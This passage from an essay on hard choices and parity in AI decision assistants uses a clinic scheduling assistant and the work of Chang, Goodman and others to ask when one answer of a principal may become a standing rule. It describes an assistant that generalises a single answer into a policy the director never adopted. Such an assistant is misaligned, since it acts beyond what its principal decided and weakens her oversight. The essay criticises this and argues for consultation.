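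When a director cannot tell which of two slots is better and guesses, she has not formed a preference, even if her guess is correct. An assistant that took epistemicism seriously would pay less attention to her past answers and more to how patients fared after each kind of booking.

A resolution can also create a commitment that works like a preference. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next time, as though she had always preferred it, but if she merely drifts into tennis, she may play soccer next time, as though she were indifferent. This is consistent with the premise that a resolution does not express a preference *by itself*. To act on a past resolution without asking, the assistant needs evidence that the principal committed to the option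 as well as evidence that she chose it.

Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the same point to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to start out uncertain about what people value and learn it from their choices. Goodman replies that someone who chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet may regard the two as on a par. In that case, the ranking a machine would look for behind her choice did not exist before she chose, and may not exist afterwards.

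### Whether a fixed way of picking implies a preference

Someone who always takes the left-hand can of soup has a habit, and nobody would say they prefer left-hand cans. The clinic's assistant could similarly leave the director's weight range at 0.3 to 0.7 and have a policy of booking the earlier slot whenever weights in that range favor different slots. This policy implies nothing about what the director prefers, so the assistant doesn't seem to be acting as if she had a preference.

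An assistant that has narrowed the principal's range to a single weight of 0.51 switches from slot A to slot B when B's continuity improves slightly, from 8 to 8.4. The assistant with the policy would keep A even if B's continuity rose to 10, so the policy does not treat the two slots as nearly equal.

But as far as bookings go, the policy is equivalent to giving the director a weight of 0.7, because the assistant books the usual doctor only when that slot wins at every weight up to 0.7. Anyone who saw only the schedule would conclude that she cares a great deal about speed.

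The assistant with the policy can truthfully tell patients that the clinic had no preference between the two slots and books the earlier one in such cases. The one with the fitted weight would say that the clinic puts speed first, which is false. If a patient asks for the other slot, the assistant with the policy can agree, since the director loses nothing by her own standards. The assistant with the fitted weight would count the change as a small loss. It might also apply the weight to other tasks, such as drafting a staffing plan for the director, and recommend temporary doctors to open up more early slots.

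Designers can therefore build an assistant that follows a regular practice without attributing a preference to anyone. Someone still has to adopt the practice, and a director who answered "A" about one patient did not adopt one. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that designers can adopt one for her. They imagine a robot programmed always to choose P over R, although the two are on a par. The designers control what the robot does, but this does not give them the authority to commit on anyone's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to the builders of a faulty voting machine that pre-empts the voters' decision, which the builders had no right to make.

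The argument therefore doesn't need the word "preference". An assistant that turns one answer into a policy is acting on a policy the director neither holds nor endorses, and the question is whether that gives her grounds for complaint.

### Whether anything is lost

The director may lose some agency when the assistant books one of two slots for her, even if both were acceptable to her. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that an AI system that cannot recognise hard choices would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang answers with the example of parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular girl and move to a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, and the child could rationally make any of them. But a child who always followed his parents' wishes would become the person they wanted and give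 up some of his own agency.

The comparison is strained for a single appointment, since letting an assistant choose one slot gives up little agency. It fits better across many bookings. Suppose 100 patients have cases that the director's range leaves open, and the assistant gives all of them the earlier slot because she once chose it. Each booking is acceptable, but together they mean that the clinic's patients rarely see a doctor who knows them. The director was not considering that outcome when she answered a question about one patient.

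The scoring model used so far cannot capture this concern. If each early booking gains 4 points of promptness and loses 4 of continuity, 100 of them gain 400 and lose 400, and the director is as undecided about the total as about a single case. The model therefore implies that she has still lost nothing, and I expect most directors would reject it at that point. Even a director who accepts it has a reason to object, because staff and patients will think the pattern reflects her priorities, and she will have to defend a priority she never set.

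A human receptionist routinely settles cases like these, however, and no one thinks this wrongs the director. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the norms of the role they fill instead of a person's preferences, and a scheduling assistant could follow the norms of a good receptionist. Wang objects that such norms can also leave options incomparable. They would here, since a good receptionist is supposed to both see people quickly and keep them with their doctors. The receptionist has discretion to choose. The director hired her knowing that she would use her judgement, and can ask her to account for it. Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that an AI agent could be accountable in this way. The director would therefore have to answer for the assistant's choices herself, which is a reason for her to decide how much discretion it gets.

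Chang takes a stricter view in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). She thinks people may always flip a coin when they are uncertain about their options, cannot compare them at all, or face a vague concept. But when the options are on a par, she thinks people may never flip a coin on "intrinsic" grounds, meaning grounds that concern how the options relate to each other. On this view, an assistant would be wrong to treat slots A and B as interchangeable even once.

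Wang disagrees, at least about light choices such as the holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* takes a middle position. It distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary choice, "plumping" and "picking", and permits only picking in hard choices. It also counts a choice as hard only if the options are ultimate ends, which appointment slots presumably are not.

Wang seems to be right about appointments. Chang's claim is also narrower than it first appears, because she contrasts intrinsic grounds with extrinsic ones, such as saving time. If a clinic fills 40 slots a day and two fifths of them are open cases, its director would get 16 questions a day. Saving time gives the director a good extrinsic reason to let something arbitrary settle most of them. But her time and her patients' continuity of care are at stake, so she should decide whether the saving is worth it.

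### What the principal can endorse

The director can endorse an answer for one case, a standing rule, or a commitment to a value. The table shows what each would require of the assistant over 20 working days and 800 bookings. As before, the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 320 of the bookings are open. All the figures are illustrative.

| What she endorses | The assistant asks | The assistant records | The assistant shows | Questions |
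|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer for one case | Which slot this patient should have | The answer, marked as not for reuse | Both slots, with a "no preference" button | 320 |
| A standing rule | Which cases it covers, which slot wins, what the exceptions are and when it ends | The rule in her words, with the weight range unchanged | A forecast beforehand, the rule behind each booking, and the results at the end | About 36 |
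| A commitment to a value | What she is putting first, why, and whether this narrows the range | Her reason and the date, and a narrower range only if she agrees to it | Her earlier answers and how they began, then the bookings that the commitment changed | About 160, plus occasional checks |

By default, an assistant should apply an answer only to the case it asked about, because when it asks about one patient, it is requesting a decision about that patient only. People seem to want the option to answer for a single case. In the experiment on sharing data with AI agents, participants asked to be consulted again next time in more than half of their answers.

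A standing rule might be: "Until 31 March, when neither slot is better, book the earlier one, unless the patient has a long-term illness." The director adopts it knowing that it covers patients she hasn't met. Setting it up takes about four questions. If one open case in ten falls under the exception or has a feature the rule doesn't cover, the assistant asks another 32 times. The rule is for cases where she has no preference, so it isn't evidence about her weights, and the assistant should not change her range because of it.

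A principal can judge a rule properly only if she sees what it would do. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues handled this problem for donated livers in the United States by simulating hundreds of rules that would automatically rank all the candidates for each liver. For each rule they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far the organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They could then discard every rule that did worse than another on some measures and better on none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

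A scheduling assistant could do the same on a small scale. The next table covers 100 open cases whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. In each case, the points gained in promptness by booking early and the points lost in continuity add up to 10.

| Rule for open cases | Patients booked early | Promptness gained | Continuity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always book the usual doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
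| Book early if the gain is at least 1.5 times the loss | 25 | 162.5 | 87.5 |
| Book early if the gain is at least as large as the loss | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| Always book early | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | About 50 | About 250 | About 250 |

Booking early whenever the gain is at least as large as the loss does better on both promptness and continuity than tossing a coin for each patient. So if the director tells the assistant to settle open cases however it likes, it can do better than chance, as long as she is willing to add one patient's scores to another's. The other four rules trade promptness against continuity, and the table gives her no reason to prefer one of them. But it lets her choose between whole patterns of bookings, which she can't do when asked about a single patient.

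A rule has to refer to facts that the assistant can check, and these can be a poor guide to what matters. Laitinen and Sahlgren list several ways in which measurable differences fail to match differences in value. For example, some things matter only once they pass a threshold. An appointment two days earlier may matter a great deal to a patient who is flying abroad tomorrow, but not at all to one who is flying next month. The assistant should therefore ask whenever it notices a fact like the flight date that the rule doesn't mention, even if the case fits the rule's wording.

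The end date gives the director a chance to review the results. When the rule expires, the assistant can tell her how many patients lost their usual doctor because of it and ask whether she wants to renew it. If she doesn't reply, the assistant should go back to asking about each case, because her silence would be weak evidence of approval.

In this example, a commitment saves fewer questions than a rule, but it can also guide decisions that no rule about slots would cover, such as the staffing plan. If the director commits to promptness, the assistant still doesn't know how much continuity she would give up for it. If she agrees that her commitment makes promptness count at least as much as continuity, her range narrows to 0.5 to 0.7, which halves the number of open cases. The assistant also has to check now and then that she still holds the commitment, since she can abandon it at any time.

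Commitments also create new hard choices. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that someone who has committed to P over R may next have to choose between P and a slightly better R. In the clinic, slot A beats slot B throughout the narrower range. But if B's continuity is 8.4 instead of 8, the threshold rises to about 0.52, which is inside that range, and the assistant has to ask again.

The assistant can help the director to commit, within limits. Villiger describes two ways a conversation with a language model might do this. It may lead a person to a reason of her own, or she may find a reason in the model's text, recognise it as one and adopt it. But if she only asks which option is better and commits to the answer, Villiger thinks her commitment is not grounded in any reason.

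If an assistant asks, "You usually choose the earlier slot. Shall I make that a rule?", the principal may agree without much thought because yes is the easiest reply. The assistant would do better to show her the opposite rule as well and ask what objections she has to it.

### Systems designed to recognise hard choices

Chang leads a project to build systems that involve people in this way. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Kit Fine. They aim to build a system that recognises when options are on a par and flags the choice to a person instead of forcing a ranking.

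Recruitment is a main application. The system applies criteria people have given it, and when two candidates are on a par, it refers the choice to the hiring committee. The committee then clarifies what matters most and helps shape "not only the outcome but the algorithm going forward". The team is also building a prototype app for personal decisions, which checks whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values at stake and prompts them for commitments that could settle it. ANU's *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, the announcement of a lecture by Chang, mentions work on both symbolic systems and those based on language models.

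Changing the algorithm after a hard choice uses that choice as a precedent, but the faculty's description doesn't specify how widely the precedent would apply. Suppose a committee prefers a better teacher to a better researcher because two lecturers are about to retire. If the system then gives teaching more weight, it will still favour teachers next year, when the department may have enough of them. If it instead records the committee's reason and the circumstances, it can ask again when the circumstances change. The project has an advantage over the clinic's assistant here because it asks people what matters to them, which gives it more to record than a letter does.

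Chang wants people involved because she thinks only they can commit. As Cherwell reports her view, no machine can do this for us, however sophisticated. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots can't commit, but they doubt that Chang's solution suits autonomous robots, because hard choices come up one at a time and users can't easily make them all in advance. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but that would make it less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest it may be simpler for the robot to treat both options as good enough and flip a coin, although it would still have to recognise that neither option was better.

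Goodman gives an example of where an advance commitment can work. The designers of a hiring algorithm must define fairness, for instance as the same rules for everyone or as similar results for men and women. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common statistical conditions for fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once, and argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par. People then have to commit to one definition, which they can build into the system. Goodman calls leaving that commitment to an AI system "unconscionable", but does not object to a system that applies a definition people have chosen.

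Wang criticises both of them, and objects that Chang doesn't explain why a machine that chooses for us must recognise hard choices, when people have long been content with ordinary software that can't. Wang's own answer is partly about trust. We would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and we may hesitate to give serious decisions to a system that never finds any choice hard. Wang adds that AI agents are more general than older software and work with less supervision. Memory also makes a difference, because an assistant that learns from answers can start giving patients the earliest slot without anyone having decided that it should, whereas an old booking program did so because somebody had programmed it to.

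All these proposals depend on the system noticing that a choice is hard. Villiger suggests programming it to look for three signs: the values differ in kind, neither dominates the other, and several explanations fit the person's past behaviour equally well. Goodman sees no obvious way to tell in advance where hard choices will arise, since small decisions can be hard too. Villiger expects parity mainly in life-altering choices such as careers, so a system built on that expectation might overlook the small, frequent choices that would give a scheduling assistant most of its precedents.

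Oxford Faculty of Law describes another project, still at an early stage, where the stakes are much higher. Goodman, now at the US Department of Defense, leads it, and Chang and Russell are among those involved. They want to develop personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face, in war games and in the field, and help the commanders choose by reference to values. Wang counts military uses among those where returning each hard choice to a person may be too slow. In such cases a commander would have to approve a rule beforehand, and could use the war games to see its consequences.
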